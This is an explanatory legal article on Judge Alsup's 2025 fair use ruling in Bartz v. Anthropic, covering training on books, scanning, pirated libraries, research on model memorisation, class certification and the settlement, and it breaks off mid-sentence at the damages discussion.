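# Judge Alsup's June 2025 fair use ruling in Bartz v. Anthropic

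## The copying, the lawsuit and the fair use test

In August 2024, three American authors filed *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright suit over books that Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, copied while building the language models behind its chatbot, Claude. These programs learn to write by processing very large amounts of existing text, and some of that text came from books Anthropic had no permission to copy. On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued his first substantive decision in the case, the *Order on Fair Use* (2025). He held that training the models on the books was lawful, and that scanning print books Anthropic had bought was lawful for a different reason. He refused to excuse Anthropic's permanent library of more than seven million pirated book files, and sent that claim to trial.

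The decision concerns a single defence, fair use. US copyright law gives a book's copyright owner the exclusive right to reproduce it, but section 107 of the Copyright Act permits some copying, called fair use, without the owner's consent. Anthropic argued that everything it had done with the authors' books qualified.

### How Anthropic got the books

Former employees of OpenAI founded Anthropic in January 2021. In January or February of that year Ben Mann, one of the founders, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew were pirated. In June he downloaded at least five million more from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library, and in July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Alsup wrote that Anthropic could have bought books in many places but preferred to steal them to avoid what its chief executive, Dario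 Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog".

Alsup described the downloading in more detail a month later, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025). Anthropic got the LibGen and PiLiMi files through BitTorrent, a protocol for downloading files from other users' computers instead of a central site. The two libraries had a common origin and many of the same titles. Before the last download, Anthropic's engineers compared PiLiMi's seven million files with what they already had and took only the two million that were missing. Even so, "seven million" is a count of files, and the number of distinct books is smaller. In one test of 82 popular titles, each of the three collections contained between 65 and 78 of them. One damages estimate in the briefs used an assumed total of five million distinct works.

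Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", according to an internal document. It stopped training on them but kept the files. Its models then took a "performance hit", so the company looked for replacements of the same quality.

In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licensing and then let the conversations lapse. His team instead spent many millions of dollars buying millions of print books, often second-hand, from distributors and retailers. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned each book into a PDF with searchable text, and threw the paper away.

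Anthropic put both its scans and its pirated files into a central library, which employees called a "research library" or "generalized data area". It planned to "store everything forever", and according to one document there was "no compelling reason to delete a book", whether or not Anthropic ever trained on it. Engineers could search the library and open individual books.

For training, Anthropic picked subsets of the library and varied the mixture from model to model to see what worked best. Each selected book then went through four rounds of copying. Engineers made a working copy, then a second copy without headers, page numbers and similar text. They converted that into a third copy made of number sequences ("tokens") that a model can process, and software duplicated this version repeatedly during training. The fourth copy was the contested one. The authors said that the finished model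 itself retained the books in compressed form and could have recited them almost word for word. They did not say that Claude had ever given a user an infringing passage. Anthropic had put filters between the model and the public, and the case concerns only what went into the models.

### The authors and their suit

Andrea Bartz writes novels, including *The Lost Night* and *The Herd*. Charles Graeber wrote *The Good Nurse*, about a murderer, and a book on cancer immunotherapy. Kirk Wallace Johnson wrote *The Feather Thief* and two other nonfiction books. Nine of their books are at issue. Anthropic pirated 22 copies of six of them, by Alsup's count, and later bought and scanned all nine.

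The authors sued on behalf of everyone in their position, which made the case a proposed class action. At first they knew only a fraction of what had happened. Bartz, Graeber and Johnson (2024), in *Class Action Complaint*, accused Anthropic of stealing "hundreds of thousands" of books, based on its admission that it had used The Pile, a public training dataset that included Books3. That count did not include the LibGen and PiLiMi downloads, which account for nearly all of the seven million. In December 2024 the authors added as plaintiffs two companies that hold rights in some of the books, one belonging to Bartz and one to Johnson and his spouse.

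In a class action, the judge normally decides whether the named plaintiffs may represent the rest, a stage called certification. Alsup had given the authors until 6 March 2025 to request it. Anthropic asked him to decide fair use first, and he agreed. It filed its motion on 27 March, according to the docket in The Fashion Law's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*. Anthropic (2025) sought judgment on every claim, so a complete win would have ended the suit before it could grow to cover millions of books. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) reports that, at a hearing about a month before the decision, Alsup said he leaned towards the split ruling he later issued.

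### Summary judgment and the gaps in the record

Anthropic had moved for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. A judge may grant it only if the facts, read in the other side's favour, still allow only one legal answer. Fair use suits this procedure fairly well because the judge decides the ultimate question as a matter of law, and a jury is needed only to resolve disputes about the underlying facts. But fair use is also a defence that the party raising it has to prove, so Anthropic bore the burden both as the side asking for judgment and as the side claiming the defence.

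Several statements in the order that look like findings of fact are therefore only assumptions, and would not bind a jury. Alsup assumed, for the authors' benefit, that the models had memorised their books, that Anthropic chose the books for the quality of their writing, and that a market in training licences could develop. He ruled for Anthropic on training despite all three assumptions.

The burden of proof hurt Anthropic on the pirated books. Anthropic argued that it had needed all the downloads for training, but its lawyers conceded at the hearing that someone who kept pirated copies for purposes beyond the fair use could not rely on that use to excuse the piracy. So it mattered which files Anthropic had trained on and what else it had done with them, and Anthropic had resisted disclosing this. It told the authors that a request about copies made for other purposes was too broad, and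 that it could not count even the copies made for training. It had handed over a spreadsheet showing the contents of various training mixtures, then took it back in April 2025. Alsup pointed out that Anthropic could have submitted such evidence without an order, and wrote that all "deficiencies must be held against Anthropic".

The authors had not asked for summary judgment. If they had, Alsup would have had to read the same evidence in Anthropic's favour. He refused to end the claim over the pirated copies, leaving liability and damages to be decided at trial.

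### The four factors

Section 107 mentions criticism, news reporting, teaching and research as examples of purposes that may be fair, and then tells courts to consider four things:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. A use counts as "transformative", and so more likely fair, if it serves a different purpose from the original's or has a different character.
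2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Fiction gets more protection than factual writing, and unpublished work more than published.
3. How much of the work the copier took. Taking all of it usually counts against fair use, but courts ask mainly whether the amount was reasonable for the purpose.
4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value. The central worry is that people will use the copy in place of buying the original.

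Judges weigh the four factors together rather than simply counting them. The U.S. Supreme Court (2023) gave its most recent guidance in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, where the majority stressed that being transformative is a matter of degree. Nearly all copying has some further purpose, so a new purpose is not enough by itself. A court must weigh how different the purpose is against the commercial character of the use.

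### One use or several

Before applying any of this, a judge has to decide what "the use" is. Most of the order follows from Alsup's answer.

Anthropic argued that it had used the books for one purpose, training. It called the downloads "intermediate" copies, made as a step toward building a model, and said the authors' complaints about pirate sites had "no place in fair use analysis". The authors argued that there were at least two uses, because Anthropic first built a huge library of potentially useful books and then trained particular models on changing selections from it. They objected separately to Anthropic's scanning of the print books.

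If training is the only use, then whatever justifies it, such as a very transformative end product, also justifies the earlier steps, including the download. If the library is a separate use, Anthropic needs a separate justification for it. That is hard to find, because people buy books in large part to keep them on hand and consult them when needed.

Alsup took his method from *Warhol*. The photographer Lynn Goldsmith took a portrait of the musician Prince in 1981 and licensed it to *Vanity Fair* in 1984, for $400, as a reference for an illustration. Andy Warhol made the illustration and then, without telling her, made a series of further portraits from the same photograph. In 2016 his foundation licensed one of these to the publisher Condé Nast for $10,000, for the cover of a magazine about Prince. The justices listed the different uses of the photograph but ruled only on the 2016 licence,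 and they expressed no view on whether Warhol had been entitled to make the pictures. They said that the same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another, and that the test is "an objective inquiry into what use was made", in which the copier's intentions do not settle the matter.

Alsup therefore looked at what Anthropic had done with the files. The company had not trained on every pirated book. It kept books after deciding never to train on them, or never to train on them again, and "hundreds of engineers" could access them for other work. He concluded that Anthropic had acquired a general-purpose library that it might use for training, among other things. The objective test also helped Anthropic, because Alsup did not treat bad faith in downloading from pirate sites as a reason to deny fair use.

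Alsup recognized that copying can involve one use or several. Google made thumbnails of web images and put them directly into its search engine, which was a single use. Its scans of books borrowed from university libraries had several uses, including a search tool, access for readers with print disabilities and backups in case the originals were lost.

The two sides also argued over an older case, *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco Inc*, in which Judge Pierre Leval (1992) had to decide whether scientists at the oil company Texaco could photocopy journal articles without paying the publishers. Texaco employed 400 to 500 researchers, so the parties in that case agreed to examine the files of one picked at random, a chemical engineer named Donald Chickering, who had copies of eight pieces from the *Journal of Catalysis*. Leval ruled against Texaco because a few subscriptions were serving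 hundreds of scientists and the photocopying was mainly meant to give each of them a personal copy. He thought a sole subscriber who made a spare copy for the laboratory, where chemicals might ruin the original, would have had a much better argument. Newman (1994) upheld the result on appeal and noted that Chickering had mostly filed the copies for later and never used five of the eight.

Alsup identified three uses in these facts. Texaco had paid for the copies in its central library, the copies in personal desk libraries infringed, and copies for the laboratory were plausibly fair but rare. Anthropic objected that Texaco's disputed copies never reached the laboratory, while its own books were used for training. Alsup called this "a fast glide over thin ice" because Texaco had at least bought its library, and Anthropic also held copies it never used for training and kept others after training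 ended.

The precedent fits less closely than that suggests. Leval treated Texaco's photocopying as one practice with mixed purposes and asked which purpose dominated, rather than judging each use separately. On that approach, Anthropic could argue that training was the dominant purpose of its library and the rest incidental. The separation is better supported by *Warhol* and by the evidence that Anthropic kept books it had no plan to train on. Alsup would have had much less to separate if Anthropic had downloaded only the books it trained on and deleted the files afterwards.

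He then applied the four factors to three groups of copies. He did not rule on another group, the copies engineers made from the library for purposes other than training, because the record contained too little information about them. In the table, "for" means that a factor favours fair use.

| | Training copies | Purchased library copies | Pirated library copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and character | For | Strongly for | Against |
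| 2. Nature of the work | Against | Slightly against | Against |
| 3. Amount taken | For | For | Against |
| 4. Market effect | For | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use, on a different ground | Not excused; claim goes to trial |

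## Why training was held to be transformative

Alsup ruled for Anthropic on training because he thought it used the books for a purpose that had almost nothing to do with reading them. The ruling covers every copy Anthropic made during training, including one that may remain in the finished model.

### One book, four copies

Anthropic's library held three pirated copies of Bartz's *The Lost Night*, one from each pirate collection, and at least one scan. Alsup said that at least one book by each author went through every stage, but he did not say which books went into which model.

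Engineers browsed the library to see what languages and subjects the books covered and whether the authors were famous. They wanted well-organised facts, captivating stories and "good writing" of a kind that an editor would like. They put a working copy of each book they chose into a training set. When they made a cleaned copy, they could also drop duplicates, such as extra copies of *The Lost Night*.

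To make the tokenised copy of a book, Anthropic simplified some words (turning "studying" into "study", for example) and replaced short strings of characters with numbers from a dictionary it had compiled. Training then adjusted the model to fit the statistical relationships between each word fragment and all the others, both within the book and across trillions of fragments from other texts.

The fourth copy was the compressed one that Alsup assumed remained in the trained model. In his order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he quoted a statement in an exhibit that the models memorised "A LOT, like A LOT", but ruled that this made no difference. Any copies that training reasonably required, "within the LLM or otherwise", served the same transformative use.

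### What "exceedingly transformative" means

People buy novels to read them, but Anthropic used them to work out how words follow one another, so that a program could answer new prompts with new text. Alsup called this use "exceedingly", "spectacularly" and "quintessentially" transformative, and "as orthogonal as can be imagined" to the ordinary use of a book.

Alsup's strong adverbs matter legally because *Warhol* requires a court to weigh the new purpose against the commercial character of the use. Claude was earning over a billion dollars a year, yet Alsup never weighed the two for the training copies. He discussed Anthropic's commercial motive only for the scanned books, where he called it "indicative, not dispositive". He did not say why, but he presumably thought the purpose of training so different that its commercial character could not outweigh it.

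### The authors' three arguments

The authors first argued that training a model was like training a person to read and write, and that they should be able to stop Anthropic from using their books for it. Alsup used the same comparison to reject their argument, reasoning that authors have no right to exclude anyone from learning as such. People may have to pay to get a book, he wrote, but it would be "unthinkable" to charge them each time they reread it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing.

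The plaintiffs also argued that Anthropic meant the models to memorise the creative parts of their books, which copyright protects, and not just facts and ideas. Alsup thought this repeated their previous argument. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act leaves methods, concepts and principles free for anyone to use, and courts have applied that limit to storytelling elements, user-friendly software design and chord progressions. He reasoned that someone who memorised the modern classics and wrote in a blend of their styles would not infringe. He added that Claude had not given the public any book's creative elements, or even one author's recognisable style.

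Section 102(b) excludes a novel's techniques from copyright protection but not its sentences, which Alsup had assumed the models held almost word for word. His answer about the sentences depends on the fact that none of them reached users.

The authors' third argument was that computers should not be allowed to do what people do. They cited *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a 2025 decision in which Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against a company that had trained a legal research tool on Thomson Reuters' headnotes, the short summaries attached to court opinions. Alsup replied that Bibas had twice stressed that the tool was not generative AI. It found court opinions on a given topic, as Thomson Reuters' own product did. Alsup thought a closer comparison would be a tool trained on legal texts to answer prompts with new legal writing. He said that in *White v. West*, Judge Jed Rakoff had found fair use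 on "facts much like those."

That precedent is weak support because Alsup did not describe its facts and Rakoff decided it in 2014, years before anyone sold a chatbot like Claude. The distinction from *Ross* is stronger, but it depends on whether the new product does the same job as the original. It does not explain why the law should treat a machine's learning like a person's, which the authors disputed.

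### Why Anthropic could copy whole books

The second factor, the nature of the work, went against Anthropic. All nine books were published and five were nonfiction, which somewhat favors fair use, but Anthropic accepted that all of them contained creative expression. Alsup also assumed that Anthropic had chosen them for that expression. He gave the factor little weight because he thought it mainly helps a court assess the other factors.

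Anthropic had copied every book in full, which could have weighed against it under the third fair use factor. Alsup relied on the Google Books decision, in which the appeals court gave less weight to how much Google had copied than to how much it had made available to the public as a possible substitute. Google scanned whole books but showed users only snippets. The plaintiffs did not claim that Claude had shown users any of their text, so Anthropic had a stronger case than Google by that measure.

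Alsup thought the authors had a stronger point when they said that Anthropic did not need their books. He accepted that it could have used other books or none, paid staff writers to produce examples of good prose, had engineers improve bad examples, or spent more on energy for extra rounds of training. Avoidable copying needs a particularly compelling justification. But the copying had to be only "reasonably necessary", not strictly necessary, and each model needed billions of words. That meant millions of books if Anthropic used only books, and hundreds of thousands even if books were a small part of the mixture. Since Anthropic reasonably needed so many, Alsup wrote, using any one of them was "about as reasonable as the next".

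Alsup treats the books as interchangeable here, which fits badly with his assumption that Anthropic had picked them as the strongest examples of writing. If the authors' books were special, Anthropic had a better reason to want them, but it was also taking more of what copyright protects. Alsup answered that the public had seen none of the text, so no disclosure weighed against the benefits of training on good writing. Much of his analysis of the third factor therefore rests on the same premise about outputs as his answer to the second argument.

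### Are models like readers?

Authors' groups and lawyers objected to Alsup's comparison of AI models to human readers. In Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case*, the Authors Guild called it "fundamentally flawed" because people who learn from books do not make digital copies of them all and store them forever for commercial purposes. The law firm Manatt's *Making Sense of the First Two Gen AI Fair Use Rulings* objects that Alsup's wording "anthropomorphizes and normalizes machine learning" in ways other courts might reject. Judge Chhabria called the comparison "inapt" in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a similar suit, two days after Alsup's ruling.

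Part of the Guild's complaint is about storage, which Alsup treated as a separate use and did not excuse for the pirated books. The rest is harder to answer. Copyright gives authors control over copying but has never given them control over reading, which makes no copies. Training involved more copying than Anthropic could count, so the fact that nobody may charge people for rereading or remembering a book does not settle whether a company may copy it.

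*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that "training" means adjusting a model's numerical parameters, called weights, to reduce its errors on a dataset, and not anything like human learning. A. Feder Cooper is a computer scientist at Yale. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, formerly represented Anthropic in this case, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difference.

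Alsup did not need the comparison to human reading, however. Fair use only comes up when someone has made a copy, so training is not unfair merely because machines make copies and readers do not. Google's scanning of library books did not resemble human reading either, and the courts still found it fair because of what the scans were for. The comparison still holds in one respect, because nobody owns a way of building a plot or pacing a sentence. A company that copies books to extract such things, and releases nothing else, is therefore not taking something that copyright reserves to the author, whether a person or a program does the learning.

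Another objection is that a program can write far more than any reader who becomes a writer. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025), however, argues that AI so far tends to enhance human research and creative work rather than replace it. But both points concern the market for books, which falls under the fourth factor.

The comparison between training a model and human reading is weakest on memorisation. The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed. Under the law, a computer counts as such an object, but a reader's memory does not. A model that has memorised a novel can also be downloaded many times, unlike a person who knows it by heart.

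### What models memorise and what users get

Alsup credited Claude's filtering software with keeping infringing text from users, and compared it to Google's limits on how many snippets one person could see. He wrote that the authors "would have a different case" if users had received infringing text, and that they could bring that case if it ever happened.

Lawyers on both sides cite research on memorisation, which is easy to overinterpret. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026), which responds partly to prospective plaintiffs who wanted to cite such work, distinguishes memorisation, extraction and market substitution. Memorisation means that a model's weights encode a piece of training text. Extraction means that someone gets the model to reproduce that text in its output. Market substitution is a legal question about whether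 the output is close and complete enough for people to use it instead of buying the book. A model may have memorised text that nobody can extract, and extracted fragments may be useless as a substitute.

Earlier studies of memorization mostly reported averages over a whole training set, so they gave little information about any particular book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured memorization of individual books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3, the first pirate collection Anthropic had used. They drew half the books at random and chose the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors suing Meta.

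The researchers moved through each book about ten characters at a time. At each step, they gave a model 50 tokens of text, or roughly 37 words, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%. As a check, they ran the same test on books published after the models' training had ended, and extracted only copyright notices and popular quotations.

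Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 49% of *The Alchemist*. Two Chinese models of similar size had memorised only about 4% and 6% of *The Alchemist*. Llama had memorised almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who is suing Meta. When the researchers entered only "Mr. and Mrs. D", Llama produced nearly the whole 304-page Harry Potter book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Its average extraction rate for passages across Books3 was only about 0.6%.

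A model may also reproduce a passage it has not memorised, because the wording is predictable. To rule this out, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) paired four Books3 titles with newer books by the same writers that Llama 3.1 70B could not have seen. *The Hunger Games*, for example, was paired with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, after the newer book's quotations from older works such as Poe's "The Raven" were removed. A passage in the older book counted as memorised only if Llama gave it a higher probability than any remaining passage in the newer one. By this test, Llama had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, just over half of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and effectively none of *Killer Instinct*.

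Much of that text would never appear in practice. If a passage has probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest threshold for any of the books was 10⁻²¹. A 95% chance of producing a passage that unlikely would require about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a more realistic limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was reproducible word for word.

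Neither study tested Claude, but Lemley and Cooper report that a team including Cooper has extracted copyrighted text from Claude and other deployed commercial systems despite the systems' filters.

The findings about memorisation are consistent with Alsup's ruling. He had assumed that Anthropic's models could recite the plaintiffs' books almost word for word, which is far more than the researchers found for most books, and he ruled for Anthropic because that text did not reach users. The finding about commercial systems bears more directly on his premise, since it shows that filters can fail. But Alsup had to decide on the evidence before him, and the plaintiffs offered no Claude output that copied their books. In their 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues argue that the case against a developer is stronger when simple prompts produce infringing text, and weaker when a user, such as a plaintiff's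 lawyer, has to run hundreds or thousands of prompts to get it.

If an author showed that Claude gave ordinary users long passages of her book, hers would be the different case Alsup described. Anthropic could no longer say that it used the book only to produce new text, and it would lose its main argument on the third factor. But she would have to prove this for her own book and a particular model. Because memorisation varies so much from one book to the next, Cooper and colleagues think class actions are a poor fit for such claims.

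Alsup's reasoning is also harder to apply to open-weight models. Their developers release the weights, so users can access whatever the model has memorised without going through the developer's filters. If the weights count as a copy of a book, each download could be a distribution of that copy. According to Lemley and Cooper, no US court has decided whether weights count as copies. A Munich court held in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, but that ruling is under appeal. An English court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find a copy only where the work is easy to extract. On that test, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of the first Harry Potter book but not of *Sandman Slim*.

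## Purchased and pirated library copies

Alsup's ruling on training did not settle whether Anthropic could keep the books it trained on. He treated the scanned and pirated copies in its central library differently because Anthropic had bought a copy of each scanned book and had paid nothing for the pirated ones.

### Replacing paper with a file

The plaintiffs accepted that Anthropic could own and keep the print books but objected to the scanning, because a scan is a new copy. Section 109(a) of the Copyright Act lets someone who owns a lawful copy sell it or throw it away, but it does not mention making another. Anthropic therefore had to show that the scans were fair use too.

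Alsup found that scanning the print books was fair use because Anthropic had bought each one, destroyed the paper original, and kept the scan inside the company, so its library held the same number of copies as before. The scans took up less space and were searchable, but Alsup regarded storage and searchability as properties of the physical object or of information about the book, not of the author's creative work.

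He relied on three precedents. In *Texaco*, Leval had suggested that copying a purchased article onto microfilm to save space might be transformative. In the Google Books case, the appeals court had approved scanning that revealed information about books. And in *Sony Betamax* (1984), the Supreme Court had let people record television programmes at home to watch later, partly because it expected most of them not to distribute the recordings. Each case involved at least one extra copy, so Alsup thought Anthropic's was stronger. He contrasted them with *Napster*, where a file-sharing service defended its users' copying as "space-shifting" although they had shared millions of copies with strangers.

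*Sony Betamax* supports Alsup best, since the viewers also had lawful access to the work and only wanted a more convenient way to use it. *Texaco* and *Google Books* support him less. Texaco had not made microfilm, so Leval's remark about it was only a suggestion. Google used its scans for a public search tool, while Anthropic's scans served roughly the same purpose as the paper books would have on a shelf.

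Anthropic argued that scanning was reasonably necessary for training and was therefore justified on the same grounds. Alsup rejected this argument, which could have excused the pirated files as well, and held that the format change was fair on its own. Under his reasoning, a scan is fair even if Anthropic never trains on it, but only if it replaces a copy that Anthropic bought. This does not cover a second file, sharing outside the company, or books that Anthropic never paid for.

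On the amount copied, Alsup reasoned that Anthropic had to copy each book in full to replace the print copy. On market effect, he assumed that a ban on scanning would have made Anthropic buy digital copies from the authors, perhaps at a higher price, but he said copyright includes no right to charge different buyers different prices for the same book. The authors also worried that files leak more easily than paper. Alsup found no evidence of that and noted that they could sue over any further copies.

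### Why the pirated copies failed

The pirated books did not replace copies Anthropic had purchased. Anthropic used them to build a library that it could have paid for, and later did pay for, so each download displaced a sale "copy for copy". On the third fair use factor, Alsup reasoned that if the purpose was to hold every available book in case it proved useful, "almost any unauthorized copying would have been too much."

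Anthropic replied that Claude did not replace the authors' books in the market, and that one lost sale per book was too small to matter. But courts have to consider what would happen if everyone could do the same. Alsup thought that, under Anthropic's argument, anyone with a loose plan to write a book review could take the book for free. Anthropic's own lawyer had said at the hearing that letting people take textbooks by claiming a research purpose "would destroy the academic publishing market".

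Anthropic also pointed out that it could have borrowed books from a library or bought them used, in which case the authors would have received nothing. Alsup answered only that it had done neither. The argument deserves a fuller reply, because it does make the authors' actual losses uncertain. Still, somebody paid for every used book when it was new, and a company that buys one leaves fewer for other readers, while a pirated download adds a copy that nobody paid for.

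Anthropic later bought print copies of books it had pirated. In his June order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Alsup wrote that a later purchase would not remove liability for the earlier theft, though it might affect the amount of statutory damages.

### Anthropic's defence of the downloads

Anthropic accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that it had acted in bad faith. Alsup applied an objective test for fair use, so he did not count this against Anthropic, but he warned that it would matter if a jury had to decide whether the infringement was wilful. A finding of wilfulness raises the maximum damages.

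The same test defeated Anthropic's argument that it had always meant to put the books to a highly transformative use.

Anthropic's best precedents concerned intermediate copying, in which copies are made on the way to a different product. In *Sega v. Accolade*, a game company copied Sega's software to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. In *Sony v. Connectix*, a company copied PlayStation software while building a program that could run PlayStation games on a computer. The appeals court found fair use both times. Anthropic argued that the court had looked only at the end use. Alsup disagreed, because Accolade had bought its game cartridges, Connectix had allegedly bought its copy too, and both made further copies solely for reverse engineering. He wrote that the court had refused to put an "artificial hurdle" in the way of a fair use, but had not given anyone an "artificial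 head start" by excusing the first copy.

This distinction is convincing for books that Anthropic downloaded and never used. It is less convincing for books used immediately for training, because neither case decided what happens when the first copy is pirated but everything done with it afterward is fair use.

### The remark about "irredeemably infringing" piracy

Alsup doubted that anyone could show it was reasonably necessary to download a pirated book they could have bought or otherwise obtained lawfully. He wrote that such piracy is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the copier immediately uses the book transformatively and immediately discards it.

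His next sentence was, "But this order need not decide this case on that rule." Anthropic had kept its copies, so he did not need to rule on what would have happened if it had deleted them. The earlier remark is therefore dictum, a statement that the decision did not rest on, and later courts need not follow it.

Even the dictum covers only works that could have been obtained lawfully. Alsup distinguished a case in which critics of a cult quoted its training manual, which was available only to trainees who had signed confidentiality agreements. He also distinguished a case about a search engine that had copied pirated images incidentally while indexing the web.

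### Anthropic asks for an appeal

On 14 July 2025, Anthropic (2025) asked Alsup to let it appeal before trial or, if not, to reconsider his ruling. It wanted the appeals court to decide whether judges should assess copying by its ultimate purpose or step by step, and whether it matters that a copy came from a pirate site. On the second question, it argued that all fair use involves copying without permission, so the lack of permission cannot count against fair use. Judge Chhabria had taken the same view as Anthropic on both questions in *Kadrey*.

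Anthropic also disputed the evidence for a general-purpose library. It said that Turvey's testimony about a "research library" concerned the scanned books, which it began buying in 2024, not the downloads of 2021 and 2022. It argued that there was no evidence that any employee had read one of the plaintiffs' books. It said it had kept the files because developers reprocess old data as their methods improve, and because deleting training data could lead plaintiffs to accuse them of destroying evidence. It also quoted Alsup's comment at the hearing that he was "not sure *Texaco* is on point", though he later called the case "instructive" in his order.

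In its reply brief of 4 August, Anthropic (2025) disclosed that it used the LibGen books to run the filter that stops Claude from reproducing copyrighted text. The pirated books therefore helped enforce a limit on outputs that Alsup had relied on when he ruled that training was fair. But running the filter is different from copying books into a training set, which fits Alsup's view that the library served several purposes. Whether it counts as a separate use depends on how broadly one defines "developing language models".

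The two sides disagreed less than their language suggests, since Anthropic conceded that lending the books to employees to read would be a separate use needing its own justification. They still disputed whether storing books for possible later use is itself a separate use.

Alsup responded on 11 August in his *Order Denying Motion to Stay* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), in which he refused to pause the case. He denied inventing the library theory. The authors had called the downloads a "standalone act of infringement", both sides had cited cases about library-building, and Anthropic had written in its own brief that collecting books was a step before training. He also cited a concession Anthropic's lawyers made at the hearing about people who keep pirated copies. Above all, Anthropic still had not said which pirated books it had trained on, and Alsup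 wanted a trial to establish that before the appeals court ruled.

The order refusing the pause did not formally decide the request for an appeal. Merchant & Gould's *District Court Refuses To Certify Fair Use Decision For Early Appellate Review* (2025) reports that Alsup denied the request, but it quotes from that order. MediaPost's *Judge Won't Halt Authors' Copyright Suit Against Anthropic* more cautiously says that he "appeared to suggest" he would refuse. A hearing on the motion was due on 28 August. That week the parties reached a settlement in principle, and Alsup's *Order re Settlement in Principle* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) cancelled the hearing.

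### Five ways to get a book

Suppose a company wants a book for training. The order settles only some of the ways it might get one.

| What the company does | Did Alsup decide it? | Likely result on his reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Buys, scans and destroys the print copy | Yes | Fair use, if the scan stays inside the company |
| Buys and scans, but keeps both copies | No | Uncertain |
| Borrows and scans | No | Depends on what happens to the scan |
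| Downloads a pirated copy, trains on it and deletes it | No, only in dictum | Infringement |
| Downloads a pirated copy and keeps it in a general library | Yes, on the facts he assumed | Not fair use |

A company that keeps both the paper book and the digital copy cannot use Alsup's most distinctive argument, that one copy replaced the other. It could still point out that the precedents he relied on allowed an extra copy. Its position would be stronger if it stored the paper book as a backup than if employees used both copies at once.

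Borrowed books are harder to assess. If the company scans a library's book, uses the scan only for training and then deletes it, no piracy is involved and the training ruling probably protects the company. If it keeps the scan for general use, it has a permanent copy it did not buy, and the format-change argument does not apply. Google also scanned borrowed books, but Alsup emphasised that it made each copy for a specific fair use and secured the copies with technical measures and contracts.

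The dictum matters most in the fourth case. Without it, a company could argue that training was its only use and that Alsup's objections to Anthropic's permanent library do not apply.

### Was training on pirated books fair use?

Lawyers disagree about whether the training ruling covers books that came from pirate sites. Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025) states the ruling without that limit and says that only the pirated library failed the fair use test. Merchant & Gould describe the ruling as covering "lawfully acquired and digitized books", and JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) similarly describes it as permitting training on legally acquired books. Kent, Ballard and colleagues (2025) go further in *AI Can Learn, but Not Loot*, calling pirated data "off limits" for training in the subtitle.

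Goodwin's reading fits the order better. Alsup described Anthropic training models on parts of all three pirate collections as well as on scans. He then held that "the training use was a fair use", with no exception for copies made from pirated files. But he refused to treat the pirated library copies as training copies. So if Anthropic downloaded a novel and then copied it into a training set, the order excuses the training copy but not the download.

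The narrower reading is still reasonable as practical advice. A company that cannot lawfully download a book cannot safely train on the download either, even if the training itself is fair. The difference had little effect on the authors' damages, because the law allows one statutory award per work, however many times the defendant copied it. It matters more for the models, because if the training copies had infringed, authors could have argued that the models were the product of infringement.

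### From three authors to a class

In his June order, Alsup refused to rule for Anthropic on the pirated books before trial, but he did not find it liable for them. He blurred this on 17 July 2025, when he wrote in the class certification order that the June order "makes clear that Anthropic is liable for all pirated copies". Anthropic objected, and in his August order Alsup said that it could still present its fair use defence at trial. The case settled before trial, so no court formally found Anthropic liable.

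Certification nevertheless meant that Anthropic faced the owners of hundreds of thousands of books instead of three authors and their companies. Alsup certified a class only for books from LibGen and PiLiMi. Those collections came with catalogues listing titles, authors and ISBNs, and with digital fingerprints that could confirm what was in each file. Books3 had little more than filenames, some as vague as "math", and 1,284 of its files were empty. Alsup refused to certify a class for the scanned books because he had already ruled that scanning and training were fair use.

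To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or an Amazon identifier. Its owner also had to have registered the copyright within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. According to Silicon Canals, these rules and the removal of duplicates reduced the seven million files to a final list of 482,460 works, about 7% as many. The owners of the listed works could claim statutory damages without proving actual loss.

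### Why Anthropic settled

Statutory damages normally run from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. An infringer who reasonably believed its copying was lawful may pay as little as $200, but that would have been hard for Anthropic to show, since Mann knew the books were pirated. For the final list, the totals would have been:

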